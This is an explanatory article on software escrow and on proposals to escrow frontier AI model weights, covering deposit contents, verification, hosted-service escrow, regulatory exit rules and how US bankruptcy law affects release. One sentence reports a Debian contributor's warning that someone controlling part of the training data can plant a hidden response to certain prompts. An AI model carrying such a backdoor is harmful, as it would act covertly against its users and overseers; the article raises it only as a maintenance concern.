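# Software escrow and proposals to escrow frontier AI model weights

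## What software escrow is and what changes with AI models

In software escrow, a vendor leaves a copy of its source code, the human-written text of a program, with a neutral third party, who gives it to the customer if the vendor closes or stops supporting the product. *Software Escrow* (Ryan and Sweet, 2024) dates the practice to the 1980s, when businesses were quickly adopting software from outside suppliers. As governments come to rely on a handful of AI companies, some people now want to do the same with the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Weights are the learned numbers that, together with a model's design, determine what it produces.

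Software escrow addresses a problem created by the way vendors sell software. A customer normally gets a licence and a working program, while the vendor keeps the source code as a trade secret. Raymond (2007), in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, gives the commercial reasons for this. Whoever holds the source code controls maintenance, support and new versions, which all bring in money, and keeping the code secret costs less than suing people who copy it. This arrangement is workable for the customer as long as the vendor stays in business.

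Suppose a regional tax agency calculates its assessments with a program from a firm of forty people and, worried by the firm's small size, insists on escrow. The firm, as depositor, places the source code, build instructions and documentation (together, the deposit) with an escrow agent. The agency is the beneficiary. A contract between the three sets the release conditions, which are the events that entitle the agency to the deposit. In this case they are the firm's closure or sixty days without support. The agent may also test whether the deposit is complete and produces a working program, a process called verification. Two years later the firm closes. The agency's program keeps working as before until the legislature changes the tax bands. The agency then applies to the agent, who confirms that the firm has closed and releases the deposit. The agency hires programmers to change the rates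 and build a new version. It does not own the software, but it typically gets a limited right to repair and maintain the program for its own use.

Vendors seldom like software escrow. Raymond observes that customers want it for protection but also for leverage in disputes over support, and that vendors fear this leverage as much as the release of their source code. Vendors sign because they would otherwise lose the sale, especially when a small developer is dealing with a large customer. The companies that build frontier models are not small developers in need of a customer, so a government may find them harder to persuade.

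### Source code and object code

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C. One line of a tax program might amount to "if income is above 50,000, apply the higher rate", and another programmer can find that line and change it. A compiler then translates the source code into object code, the binary instructions that a processor executes. *End User Liability for Software Developed with Trade Secrets* (Patterson, 2011) describes the reverse translation as difficult and imperfect, and much more so as programs grow more complex. Raymond compares object code to a finished meal and source code to its recipe, which lets any skilled chef make the dish again after the original chef has died.

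The distinction also matters in law. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), the case at the centre of Patterson's article, Intel had obtained a circuit-simulation program from a vendor that built it with source code stolen from Silvaco. Silvaco argued that Intel was using the secrets in that code by running the program. A California appeals court disagreed, holding that someone who executes object code neither uses the underlying source code nor learns the secrets in it. A federal court in Utah had earlier taken a conflicting view in *ClearOne v. Chiang*. The California court's reasoning also applies to escrow, since a customer can run a program for twenty years without learning what they would need to know to change it.

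### Hosted software

The tax agency in the example at least had the object code. Much business software now runs on machines that the vendor owns or rents, and customers use it over the internet. This is called software as a service, or SaaS. Gossler points out in *Source Code Escrow in SaaS Agreements* that a SaaS customer has no copy of the object code and may also depend on the vendor to store its data.

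Customers have less time to respond to a vendor's failure when the vendor hosts the software. With installed software, according to Lowenstein's *Source Code Escrow Agreements Are Reaching for the Cloud*, a vendor's bankruptcy generally causes no immediate trouble, so traditional contracts can make the customer wait sixty days or more for the deposit. When a hosted service fails, the customer loses access immediately, and minutes of downtime can do real damage. Source code alone is then of little use because the customer has nowhere to run it.

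The usual remedy is a much larger deposit. Morgan Lewis' *SaaS Escrow Considerations, Part 1* (2017) adds the object code and any ancillary software the application needs, and Lowenstein goes as far as including a standby site that can take over. But the Lowenstein lawyers doubt how well this works, because moving an application, its data and its hosting in an emergency may be worse than the outage. Gossler also notes that when many customers share one platform, the vendor cannot properly hand the shared parts to any one of them.

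Most customers use frontier models as hosted services. If the tax agency has a model summarise its letters, it sends text over a network and receives text back, but holds no part of the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so an organisation can store and run it on servers it controls, as Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Versus Proprietary AI Models* describes. Releasing escrowed weights to a government would put it in roughly the same position, so experience with open-weight models is the best available guide to what such a deposit would be worth.

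### What an AI model consists of

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides an AI model into its architecture, its parameters (which include the weights) and the inference code that runs it.

When the model summarizes one of the agency's letters, a component called the tokenizer first cuts the text into short pieces and gives each piece a number. The architecture is the fixed plan of calculations applied to those numbers, mostly multiplication and addition, layer after layer. Training produces the weights, which are the values the model multiplies by. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is finished. Running a trained model this way is called inference.

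Model weights can't be used without the other components needed to run the model, so an escrow deposit has to include those too. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if outsiders get the complete weights and tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

When Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023, it supplied the weights and the inference code (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?*). That is enough for a researcher with a suitable machine to run the model, but a ministry with thousands of staff also needs a serving stack, the software that runs inference for many users at once. The stack includes kernels (small programs that do the arithmetic on a particular chip), schedulers that group requests together,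 caches that keep intermediate results for reuse, routing that spreads work across machines, and interfaces through which other programs connect. Vendors also run safeguards around the model, such as filters, monitoring and account controls, which are not included in a copy of the weights.

### Weights compared with source and object code

Weights are technically closer to object code than to source code, although, like source code in an ordinary escrow, they are what the vendor guards most closely. They run, given the software just described, but nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. The rule about tax bands, for example, isn't stored in a single line that a programmer could change.

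It is also impossible to work back from the weights to the materials that went into them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, call training a form of lossy compression, in which some of the information in the training data is permanently lost. They compare this to being unable to take a cake apart and be confident of every ingredient and of how the baker made it. Rebuilding a model requires the training data, the code that filtered and processed it, and the training code with its settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who publish weights mostly withhold these.

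But the training materials are not quite source code either. A programmer with the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, can reliably rebuild the binary. The FAQ to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* contrasts this with AI training, which is hard to replicate even for the people who built the system. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that a rebuild might not produce identical weights even from a release in the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades releases by completeness and requires all 17 components for that class. So there is no recipe in Raymond's sense. A beneficiary with all the training materials could train something similar in a new training run, but would need the weights to get the same model. A source-code deposit can leave out the object code because a compiler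 can produce it again, but a deposit for a frontier model has to include the weights, as well as training materials if the beneficiary is to make deep repairs.

Smaller repairs are easier with weights than with object code. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples to suit a particular task or change how it answers. Nobel and colleagues accept this but stress that without the original training data, an outsider cannot retrain the model from the beginning or change its architecture, and often cannot trace a fault to its cause. One of their examples is a model's frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from a formal register of Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders can only make an educated guess. Users of open weights therefore still depend on the original developer for any substantial update, and in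 an escrow case that developer may no longer be operating.

Experts disagree about how much of the training material a maintainer needs. The Open Source Initiative argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, because practitioners do not necessarily use it when they modify a trained model. Its definition of open source AI requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data that they cannot legally share.

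A contributor to a mailing-list thread at Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, took a stricter position. In *Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025) (DFSG stands for the Debian Free Software Guidelines), the contributor granted that weights are enough for some modifications but doubted that they are enough for all, and objected that they do not show how the model was built. The contributor also warned that someone who controls a small portion of the training data can plant a hidden response to certain prompts, which is much harder to find without the data. For escrow, the disagreement is narrower than it appears, because even the more permissive side wants much more than weights.

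Ryan and Sweet, who work for a company that sells escrow, likewise hold that an AI deposit needs both code and data. Their argument does not separate the data needed to run a system from the data needed to maintain it. Their example is a facial recognition system that compares camera images with stored ones, so it needs its data every time it runs. A language model does not look things up in its training data once it is trained. A government could probably keep a language model service going for six months without the training data, but would be worse off without it if it expected to maintain the model for years.

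A model's weights contain some information about its training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) presents a method that uses published weights to select texts from a large collection. In some cases, a model trained on the selected texts performed nearly as well as the original. The method addresses fine-tuning data, and the texts it selects are substitutes that may not match the real ones. It might help a beneficiary who has lost the developer's support make later adjustments to the model, but it falls far short of recovering everything used to build a frontier model.

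Gossler remarks that finding and fixing a fault in an unfamiliar codebase takes time even with the source code. Engineers who inherited a frontier model would face that problem in both the serving stack and the training code, without the staff who knew why the developer had built them that way.

### Why governments ask about continuity

Government departments use frontier models through a few companies. Any of these companies can withdraw its service, or change the model so that a department is no longer using the version it tested. A company can also become unable to provide the service because of insolvency, an attack or an order from its own government. These risks became concrete in 2026, when the Pentagon had a dispute with one of its AI suppliers and a US Commerce Department order of 12 June then suspended two frontier models. Hengesbaugh's *US government order forces commercial suspension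 of two frontier AI models* cites the suspension as a reason to plan for models becoming unavailable.

A government that wants an escrowed copy as insurance faces three questions. The first is whether the agent will release the copy when it is needed, since a contract, a court or a bankruptcy trustee may block the release. In the United States, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code protects some of a licensee's rights. The second is whether the copy will run on hardware and serving software that the government can obtain. The third is whether anyone can keep the copy safe from theft and current enough to be useful.

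## What goes into a deposit and how it is checked

A customer has the most bargaining power before it signs the licence, so the tax agency in the earlier example would do best to negotiate its escrow at the same time. In a three-party agreement the vendor, the customer and the agent all sign, and the customer has a say in what the vendor deposits and what the agent does with it. In a two-party agreement only the vendor and the agent sign, and the vendor registers its customers as beneficiaries afterwards. *When Your Software Supplier Lets You Down* (Clarke, 1994) describes suppliers who set up deposits themselves and added each new customer to a schedule. This saves a vendor with hundreds of customers a lot of negotiation, but the customers get terms they did not help to write. A government that wanted a frontier model escrowed would probably insist on signing, because it would have to negotiate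 the deposit's contents item by item.

### What the vendor deposits

According to Baldia's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, a deposit should contain whatever a reasonably technical person needs to run, maintain and modify the software independently. Source code alone is rarely enough. For custom software, *A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow*, by Weigl, Binder and colleagues, adds licences for the components, documentation, test cases, design models, compilers, configuration files and any databases the program uses. If the tax agency's vendor left out the test cases, the agency could still change its tax bands, but it could not quickly tell whether the change had broken its refund calculation.

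Vendors have reasonable objections to long lists. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* (2004) mentions contracts that demand "schematics" or "designs" from programmers who may not know what the terms refer to. Some useful items may not exist yet. If the vendor has never written down how to build the program, someone has to do it for the escrow, and the parties must agree who pays. The vendor can normally leave out tools that anyone can buy, provided it records their names and versions, but some of those tools may no longer be sold by the time the deposit is released.

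Code from other companies causes more trouble. A word processor may contain another supplier's spell checker, and the vendor may have neither the spell checker's source code nor the right to deposit it. The vendor can ask the supplier for permission. If that fails, the customer may be able to get support directly from the supplier, since the vendor's bankruptcy does not put the supplier out of business. Weigl and colleagues warn that a vendor may also deliberately put parts of its own program into compiled libraries, so that the program builds but nobody else can modify those parts.

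### Updates and fees

A deposit loses value each time the vendor ships a new version without depositing it. According to Baldia, vendors typically update the deposit every sixty days while software is under development and with every new release once it is finished. The vendor also signs an inventory form for what it sends. EscrowTech's *Understanding Software Escrows* (2022) explains that the form is the vendor's own representation of the contents. The customer therefore has grounds for complaint if the form is false, but the agent does not vouch for its accuracy.

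Someone also has to notice when the updates stop. The Computer & Internet Lawyer article gives this job to the customer, who should expect a notice from the agent for every release the customer installs. Iron Mountain, an American company that was a major escrow agent for many years, charged separately for automatic notices, according to Escode's *Escrow protection for licensees*. (Escode, a British agent, now runs Iron Mountain's former escrow business and still hosts some of its pages.) A customer that didn't buy the notices would have had to keep checking the account.

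The vendor usually pays the fees, though customers often reimburse it and some pay the agent directly. Prices are hard to compare because most agents quote privately. Escode's basic service starts at around £1,600 a year, according to its competitor Codekeeper. Verification costs more, and often much more than the escrow itself.

The fee is small, but the customer can lose the protection of the escrow if it goes unpaid. Baldia notes that agents commonly reserve the right to terminate if the responsible party does not pay within about thirty days of a default. If the agreement is terminated without a release, the deposit goes back to the vendor. According to Escode's *What you need to know about the software escrow release process*, an agent will not release a deposit while fees are outstanding, although any party may pay them. A vendor close to insolvency is quite likely to miss this payment,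 so a customer should arrange to receive copies of the invoices even when the vendor pays them.

### Levels of verification

The cheapest check is a file inventory. Escode's *Escrow verification services FAQ* describes Iron Mountain's standard inspection, in which staff opened the package and compared it with the vendor's description. If the description listed three CDs labelled A, B and C, they counted the CDs and read the labels. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* describes a $295 service that lists every file with its size, type and hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). ICANN (2022), which coordinates the internet's domain names, has agents run automated checks of this kind on the customer records that domain sellers place in escrow. If a hash does not match, the seller must fix the error before the agent accepts the deposit.

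A matching hash shows that a file arrived unaltered, but the file may be last year's code, or the deposit may include only forty of the fifty files the program needs. Similarly, an escrow agent could confirm that it holds an exact copy of a file of model weights without knowing whether those weights belong to the model that customers are using.

In a compile test, the agent runs the source code through the compiler. This exposes missing source files and often missing instructions. But an incomplete deposit can still pass if the agent's machine already has a library that the deposit lacks, or if one of the vendor's programmers explains a step by phone. The test also cannot expose code hidden in compiled libraries, and it may produce a different version from the one the customer runs. To check the version, Iron Mountain sold a further test that compared the newly built files with the customer's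 copy. Such comparisons need care because, as Weigl and colleagues point out, the same source code can produce different files under a different version of the compiler.

A full build in a clean environment tests whether the program can be built without undocumented help. The agent starts with an empty machine, installs only what the deposit contains or names, and follows the written instructions to produce the finished program. Iron Mountain recommended doing this away from the developer's offices, because a customer would work under the same conditions after a release.

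Some tests sold as rebuilds are less strict. Escode's *Depositing documentation* describes a procedure in which an Escode consultant works with the vendor and witnesses the rebuild, sometimes at the vendor's site. This is good evidence that the files are sufficient for the vendor's engineers, but they already know the program and may be unavailable when the customer needs them. Escode's *Testing and verification* also lists a version that confirms the customer's internal team can do the rebuild. That version would be far more informative for a government that expects to operate without the vendor.

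At the most thorough level, the agent installs the program it has built and tests its functions, which can reveal faults that a build would not. In ASIS International's *With IT You Get Escrow* (2005), an Iron Mountain executive describes a retailer whose deposit included licence keys for adding cash registers to its stores. The keys could not activate any. In another case, the deposit had no build instructions, and having them written cost $80,000. New Jersey's transit authority had a deposit tested and found everything in order. The executive says escrow and verification together usually cost just under five percent of the cost of the software.

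Even a working system can depend on resources outside the deposit. Weigl and colleagues built a tool to help agents review deposits and tried it on aTunes, an open-source music player with about 82,000 lines of code. The program built successfully, and the result matched the official release apart from some files for other operating systems. But the tool flagged 88 source files that seemed to use outside resources, including 71 that seemed to call web services such as Last.fm. These calls served optional features, so aTunes could still have played music without them. In a tax program, a similar call might fetch exchange rates for foreign income. It would work during the test but fail if the service later closed or cancelled the vendor's account.

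Testing the running system also reveals little about whether anyone can change the program later. Weigl and colleagues tried to measure this by combining two figures. Cyclomatic complexity (CC) is the number of independent routes through a piece of code, and comment density (C) is the percentage of lines that explain the code to a human reader. Their score is CC / (1 + C/100), so a file with a complexity of 30 and 20 percent comments scores 25. Reviewers can use high scores to choose which files to read first. The score doesn't measure whether the comments are accurate, and reviewers still have to look for documents that cover the whole design. The team found no description of aTunes's architecture, and they expected this to slow down anyone learning how the parts fit together.

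Each of these tests covers one deposit on one date. Iron Mountain recommended some level of testing for every update to mission-critical software. For less critical software, it noted that customers typically required a test with each major version or bug fix.

### Where the failure figures come from

Companies that sell escrow often warn that most deposits are incomplete. Figures for this date back to at least 20 April 2009, when Iron Mountain's press release *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* reported that 66 percent of deposits were incomplete and 92 percent required additional input from programmers. Both figures came from Iron Mountain's own statistics, although the headline credits a "study", and the company gave no sample size, period or definition of "incomplete". The press release also describes a survey in which IDG Research Services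 asked 174 technology and business leaders about their practices and opinions. In that survey, 46 percent thought it critical or very important to have the right to third-party verification.

The numbers later changed. The undated FAQ that Escode hosts reports that "over 76%" of deposits were incomplete, repeats the 92 percent figure, and adds that 38 percent of verified deposits had no configuration or build instructions. Again, it gives no sample size. A directory listing for Iron Mountain gives a higher figure, 80–90 percent, and attributes it to unnamed studies.

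All of these figures come from a company that sold verification. NCC Group's *Annual report and accounts* shows that verification still brought in £12.2 million of Escode's £33.2 million revenue in the six months to 30 September 2025. The FAQ's figure for incomplete deposits also covers only deposits sent in for analysis. It may overstate the overall failure rate if customers order tests mainly when they already doubt a vendor, or understate it if vendors prepare more carefully when they expect a test.

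If both 2009 percentages describe the same deposits, at least 26 percent were complete but still needed a programmer's help. While the vendor is in business, getting that help may take one phone call. After the vendor has closed, the same gap could take weeks to fix, or cost the $80,000 in the executive's example.

There is little independent evidence to compare with these claims. Weigl and colleagues, whose work was publicly funded, cite critics who argue that released material is often unusable, but they did not count failures themselves. Also, aTunes was a public project, not a real deposit. It seems safe to assume that an unverified deposit may well not work, but none of the percentages is reliable enough for a government to estimate its own risk from.

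### Escrow for hosted software

A deposit for hosted software needs the object code as well as the source code. According to the Iron Mountain FAQ, the deposit will not be useful unless it also includes information about the vendor's operating environment and the customer's own data. In practice, the information about the operating environment consists of deployment scripts, the files that specify which servers, databases and network settings a cloud provider should create.

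For cloud-hosted software, an escrow agent can hold the credentials to the vendor's cloud account, the passwords and keys that let somebody else take over the existing service. Or it can set up a standby environment, a second copy of the whole system on separate infrastructure. Escode tests the first arrangement with access verification, which checks that the credentials work, and the second with replicate verification, which rebuilds the cloud environment elsewhere.

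Credentials are cheaper than a standby environment but less reliable. The vendor can change a password the day after the test, and the cloud provider can suspend the account if the vendor stops paying. Credentials also don't help if the cloud provider causes the outage. A standby environment avoids these problems, but someone has to pay for it, update it with every release and keep copying data into it. If the tax agency switched to a standby system with last month's records, it would send reminders to people who had since paid.

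Hosted escrow is thus closer to a contract for continuity of service than to a deposit of code. An ordinary deposit gives the agency the means to repair a program it already runs, so it can spend months finding programmers. With hosted software, somebody has to supply working servers, current data and people to operate them, perhaps within hours. Storage alone cannot provide these, so the escrow agent or another contractor has to act as a reserve supplier. Since most customers use frontier models as hosted services, a government that wants the service to continue without a long interruption should judge a proposed escrow of weights by this more demanding standard.

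### What financial supervisors ask for

Supervisors have for years required banks and insurers to plan for the loss of a supplier. Most of the rules require that the firm can cope with the loss, without specifying how, though sellers of escrow sometimes present them as a reason to buy.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS2/21* sets out what the regulator expects of British banks and insurers when they outsource. For each material arrangement, a firm should develop, maintain and test a business continuity plan and a documented exit strategy, including a plan for a "stressed exit", such as one after the supplier's insolvency. The PRA has no preferred form of exit. It gives escrow as an example of the temporary measures that firms should "actively consider" to keep using a service or technology for a transitional period. NCC Group's *UK PRA publishes rules for outsourcing and third-party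 risk management* (2021), published when the company owned an escrow business, also notes that the PRA "does not mandate or favour a single resiliency option".

The PRA also says that buying an off-the-shelf machine learning model may fall outside its definition of outsourcing. If the arrangement is material, the PRA still expects the bank to apply controls as robust as those for outsourcing of equivalent importance or risk.

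The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires them to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. Ryan and Sweet write that firms can satisfy regulations such as DORA through escrow. Even if they are right, a firm could also comply by using a second supplier or a system of its own.

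India's central bank went further in its *Master Direction on Information Technology Governance, Risk, Controls and Assurance Practices* (2023), which required banks and other regulated institutions to obtain the source code of all critical applications from their vendors. Where that was impossible, they had to set up an escrow "or other arrangements" that adequately reduced the risk of the vendor's default. If they chose escrow, it had to include all product updates and fixes.

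On 31 July 2026 the central bank issued new Directions that consolidate and update its technology rules, with a separate text for each type of institution, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Cybersecurity, Technology Risk, Resilience and Assurance Framework, July 31, 2026* (2026). The consultancy Ogma lists source-code escrow for critical applications from outside vendors among the subjects the Directions cover. A bank that built such an application on a frontier model would struggle to meet a rule like the 2023 one through the model's source code or an escrow, unless the developer agreed to hand over one of its most closely guarded assets. The bank would realistically have to rely on "other arrangements", such as a second model it had already tested for the same work.

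## Release conditions and what bankruptcy does to them

The tax agency in the earlier example got the deposit easily because the vendor had closed and nobody objected. A vendor still in business may well object, and so may the trustee of a bankrupt one. The outcome then depends on how precisely the contract defines the release conditions and, after a bankruptcy filing, on rules that override parts of the contract.

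### The usual conditions

The usual release conditions are the vendor's insolvency, the end of its business, a failure to support the software, the end of the product and a change of control. Westermeier (2010), in *Strategies Relating to the U.S. Bankruptcy Laws and Information Technology*, treats failure to support and the end of the business as the normal ones. Parties may add events that threaten the vendor's performance before it has defaulted on anything. Small differences in wording determine how much the customer has to prove:

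| Condition | Harder to prove | Easier to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | The vendor "becomes insolvent" | The vendor files a bankruptcy petition |
| End of business | The vendor "ceases to operate in the ordinary course" | The vendor dissolves, according to the company register |
| Failure to support | The vendor "materially fails to maintain the software" | A fault that stops the program remains unrepaired thirty days after written notice |
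| End of product | The vendor "abandons the product" | The vendor announces a date on which support ends |
| Change of control | "Effective control" passes to a competitor | Another company acquires more than half of the voting shares |

In a 1992 model escrow agreement, which Raymond quotes, a committee of the American Bar Association included both the vendor's insolvency and a bankruptcy petition as release conditions. If a creditor filed the petition, the vendor had sixty days to get it dismissed. Insolvency is harder for a customer to prove because the vendor controls the accounts that would show it, whereas a bankruptcy petition is a public record.

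Failure to support is the release condition closest to the customer's real problem, but it is also the most open to dispute. A vendor that answers support calls but doesn't fix the faults can still claim to provide "reasonable" maintenance. The tax agency would do better with a clause that specifies the kind of fault, the form of notice and the number of days allowed for repair.

A change of control is easy to prove but may not harm the customer, since the new owner may have more engineers than the old one. If the customer mainly fears that a buyer will drop the product, a release condition tied to the end of support addresses that directly.

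Some customers would like much looser conditions. Raymond imagines a release whenever the customer alone decides that its use of the software is under reasonable threat, or when the vendor's key engineers are no longer available. Lowenstein Sandler advises vendors not to agree to release conditions that are too easy to meet, and suggests reminding customers that they may be unable to maintain the code themselves.

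### A release, day by day

Contracts set their own time limits. Suppose the agency's contract gives the vendor ten business days to object, and the vendor is still in business but has left a serious fault unrepaired for two months.

On day 1, the agency sends the escrow agent a written demand that names the release condition, with the fault report and the unanswered reminders attached. On day 2, the agent checks that the demand comes from an authorised person and that its own fees have been paid, then sends the vendor a copy of the demand. The vendor has until day 16 to respond. If it doesn't, the agent delivers the deposit to the agency on day 17.

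But on day 12 the vendor sends a contrary instruction, a written statement that the release condition has not occurred. The agent keeps the deposit until the parties settle or someone with authority decides the dispute. Westermeier describes expedited arbitration as a common way to decide such disputes. If the parties appoint an arbitrator on day 20 and the arbitrator takes thirty days, the agency receives the deposit on about day 51, and its programmers can't start learning the code until then.

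The dispute can take far longer if the contracts have conflicting terms about who should hear it. Štorha (2020), in *Software source code escrow agreement and legal obstacles of its execution*, points out that the escrow agreement may provide for arbitration while the licence or maintenance agreement, which sets out the vendor's duties, names a different forum. A civil court may then have to decide whether a release condition occurred. A customer can avoid this by using the same dispute clause in every contract.

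Raymond also describes a less common arrangement, release on demand, in which the agent hands over the deposit as soon as the customer asserts that a condition has occurred. A vendor that disagrees must seek a remedy afterwards. Under this arrangement, the agency would get its code on day 2. But the vendor could lose control of a trade secret because of a mistaken demand, and a later ruling could not undo the disclosure once the customer's programmers had read the code. Vendors that have to accept release on demand can ask for time to fix the problem before the condition counts as met.

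### When the vendor files for bankruptcy

Suppose that on day 12 the vendor files for bankruptcy in the United States instead of answering. In a chapter 7 case, a trustee sells the company's property and pays its creditors. In a chapter 11 case, the company normally keeps running while it reorganises and has most of a trustee's powers. In both cases the company's property forms an estate, which the trustee (or the company acting as one) manages for the creditors' benefit.

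A bankruptcy filing immediately triggers the automatic stay, a broad ban on attempts to take or control estate property without the bankruptcy court's permission. Vendors normally keep ownership of the code they deposit, so a trustee has a good argument that the deposit belongs to the estate even though the escrow agent holds it. Ignoring the stay can lead to punitive damages. In a 1987 case that Raymond describes, Codex, a buyer of computer equipment, had to pay them after it cancelled its contract with a seller that had filed for bankruptcy. The appeals court held that Codex needed permission even if it had a valid reason to cancel.

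Trustees have a financial reason to resist a release. Conley and Bryan (1985) explain in *Software Escrow in Bankruptcy* that the estate gets a lower price for software when others have the source code. According to Lowenstein Sandler, buyers value released code substantially less even when the customer must keep it confidential. A prospective buyer may therefore offer to maintain the software for customers who agree not to take the deposit, which could well be better for the tax agency than receiving the code.

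The Bankruptcy Code also has a general rule against clauses triggered by bankruptcy itself, which lawyers call ipso facto clauses. Under section 365(e), a contract that both sides still have to perform cannot end or change solely because one party is insolvent, has filed for bankruptcy or has had a trustee appointed. The rule is meant to stop suppliers and customers from abandoning a company as it tries to recover. A bankruptcy filing is therefore the easiest escrow release condition to challenge, even though it is also the easiest to prove.

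A trustee can go further and reject the contract altogether. Section 365(a) lets trustees, with the court's approval, either assume an executory contract and continue with it, or reject it and stop performing. A contract is executory if both sides still have important duties under it. Most software licences are executory because, for example, the customer still owes fees and confidentiality and the vendor still owes maintenance.

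*Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985) showed how badly rejection could hurt a licensee. According to Quimbee's *Lubrizol Enterprises v. Richmond Metal Finishers*, Richmond licensed a metal-coating technology to Lubrizol in 1982 and promised to notify it of patent infringement. Richmond then went bankrupt and wanted to reject the licence. The appeals court allowed this because the contract was executory and rejection would benefit Richmond, and its test did not consider the harm to Lubrizol. Lubrizol lost its right to use the technology and kept only a claim for money against a company that could not pay its debts. The judges acknowledged that such rulings could have a "general chilling effect" on dealings with companies in financial difficulty.

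Under *Lubrizol*, an escrow customer could lose the right to run the program it already had, as well as access to the deposit.

### What section 365(n) protects

Congress responded three years later with *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If a trustee rejects an intellectual property licence, the licensee can now either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep its rights to the intellectual property as they stood immediately before the bankruptcy case began. According to Westermeier, licensees generally recover very little in damages.

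A licensee that keeps its rights can go on using the technology and enforce any exclusivity it was promised. The rights last for the remaining term of the contract plus any extension the licensee can demand without the vendor's consent. If the tax agency has a one-year licence renewable only with the vendor's consent, and the vendor files for bankruptcy in the ninth month, section 365(n) protects the agency for three months.

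A licensee can retain its rights only as they stood before the case, so Westermeier warns that "you cannot retain rights you never had". If the agency's licence only lets it run object code, that might be the only right it keeps. Westermeier recommends granting a source code licence from the first day, including the right to copy and modify the code, and making only the exercise of those rights conditional on a release. In *Bankruptcy of supplier*, Virginia's technology agency, VITA, similarly advises public buyers that the state should have a present right to use and repair the software even while it has no copy of the source code.

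#### What the licensee pays

The licensee must keep making all royalty payments due under the contract. It also gives up any right to deduct what the vendor owes it, along with certain priority claims against the estate.

The statute does not define royalties, and courts have not relied on what the contract calls a payment. In the *Prize Frize* case, which Westermeier discusses, the licensee had agreed to pay a licence fee of $1.25 million, with $300,000 at signing and the rest at $50,000 a month. It stopped paying because it believed the technology had a design defect. When the licensor went bankrupt and rejected the contract, the licensee chose to keep its rights and argued that licence fees were not royalties. It lost and had to pay the balance without any deduction for the defect.

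An undivided annual fee for software and support can lead to the same dispute. The vendor no longer provides support after rejection, but the trustee may demand the whole fee. VITA therefore tells buyers to list maintenance fees separately and to state in the contract that these fees fall or end if the vendor stops maintaining the software. Westermeier suggests setting a specific royalty to be paid after rejection and considers 10 to 20 percent of the annual maintenance fee reasonable in most cases. At those rates, if the tax agency paid $100,000 a year for maintenance, it would owe $10,000 to $20,000 a year after a rejection.

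Keeping the software can also limit what a customer recovers for earlier failures. Ontario Hydro, a Canadian public utility, claimed about $3.6 million from EI International, mostly for the cost of correcting deficient software. EI International went bankrupt and rejected the contract, and Ontario Hydro kept the software. The court allowed only the out-of-pocket costs the utility had incurred before the bankruptcy filing.

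#### Why maintenance ends

After rejection, the licensee can enforce exclusivity but cannot force the vendor to perform the rest of the contract, so maintenance, training, new releases and warranties all end. Congress preserved the licensee's use of what already exists, which costs the estate little. Rejection would give a bankrupt vendor no relief if it had to keep engineers on its payroll for every licensee.

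As FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use* explains, the licensee also gets no rights in intellectual property that the vendor creates after the bankruptcy filing. The tax agency could keep version 6 of its program but would have no claim to version 7 if the reorganised vendor finished it a year later. The agency would then have a greater need for the source code, because nobody else would have a duty to repair version 6.

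#### Why escrow should be a supplementary agreement

Section 365(n) protects rights under the licence and under "any agreement supplementary to" it. According to the Senate report on the bill, which Raymond quotes, Congress had escrow agreements in mind. The licensee keeps its rights under a supplementary agreement even if the trustee rejects that agreement too. VITA and Westermeier recommend stating in the escrow agreement that it is supplementary to the licence within the meaning of section 365(n), so that a trustee cannot present it as a separate contract.

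After rejection, the licensee can request in writing any copy of the intellectual property that the trustee holds, to the extent the contracts entitle it to one. The trustee also must not interfere with a contractual right to obtain the material from someone else, such as an escrow agent. Similarly, in the weeks or months before the trustee decides whether to reject the contract, the trustee must, on written request, either perform the contract or hand over the material it holds, to the extent the contracts provide, and must not interfere with the escrow arrangement. Without this rule, a trustee could block a release by postponing the decision.

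#### Whether bankruptcy can be the trigger

Lawyers disagree about whether section 365(n) protects a clause that releases the deposit because the vendor has filed for bankruptcy. Westermeier believes such clauses are enforceable under the 1988 amendment. Raymond is less certain because section 365(n) does not mention the general bar in section 365(e). Raymond also found no court decision that settled the conflict. Congress clearly wanted escrow to work, which favours Westermeier's view. But the *Lubrizol* court recognised the harm to licensees and still applied the statute as written, so a customer would be unwise to rely on a judge's sympathy.

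Customers can avoid the problem by naming other events as release conditions. Section 365(e) does not list a trustee's rejection of the licence or a failure to provide maintenance among its forbidden triggers. An agreement with these conditions could also mention bankruptcy, provided release does not depend on it.

A customer has a weaker case for release if the trustee assumes the licence, which requires the trustee to cure existing defaults or promise to do so promptly, and to give adequate assurance of future performance. Raymond sees little reason for a release then, at least in theory. After assuming the licence, the trustee can usually transfer it to a buyer. Section 365(f) may defeat a clause that releases the deposit because of such a transfer, so change of control is another unreliable trigger in bankruptcy.

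The trustee might also try to sell the software "free and clear" of other people's interests under section 363(f). In 2003 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt landlord sell land free of a tenant's lease under this section, and Raymond worried that software licensees could lose their rights by the same reasoning. But Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* says that the rights preserved by section 365(n) generally survive a sale. A customer that receives notice of a sale should still object promptly and ask the court to protect its interest.

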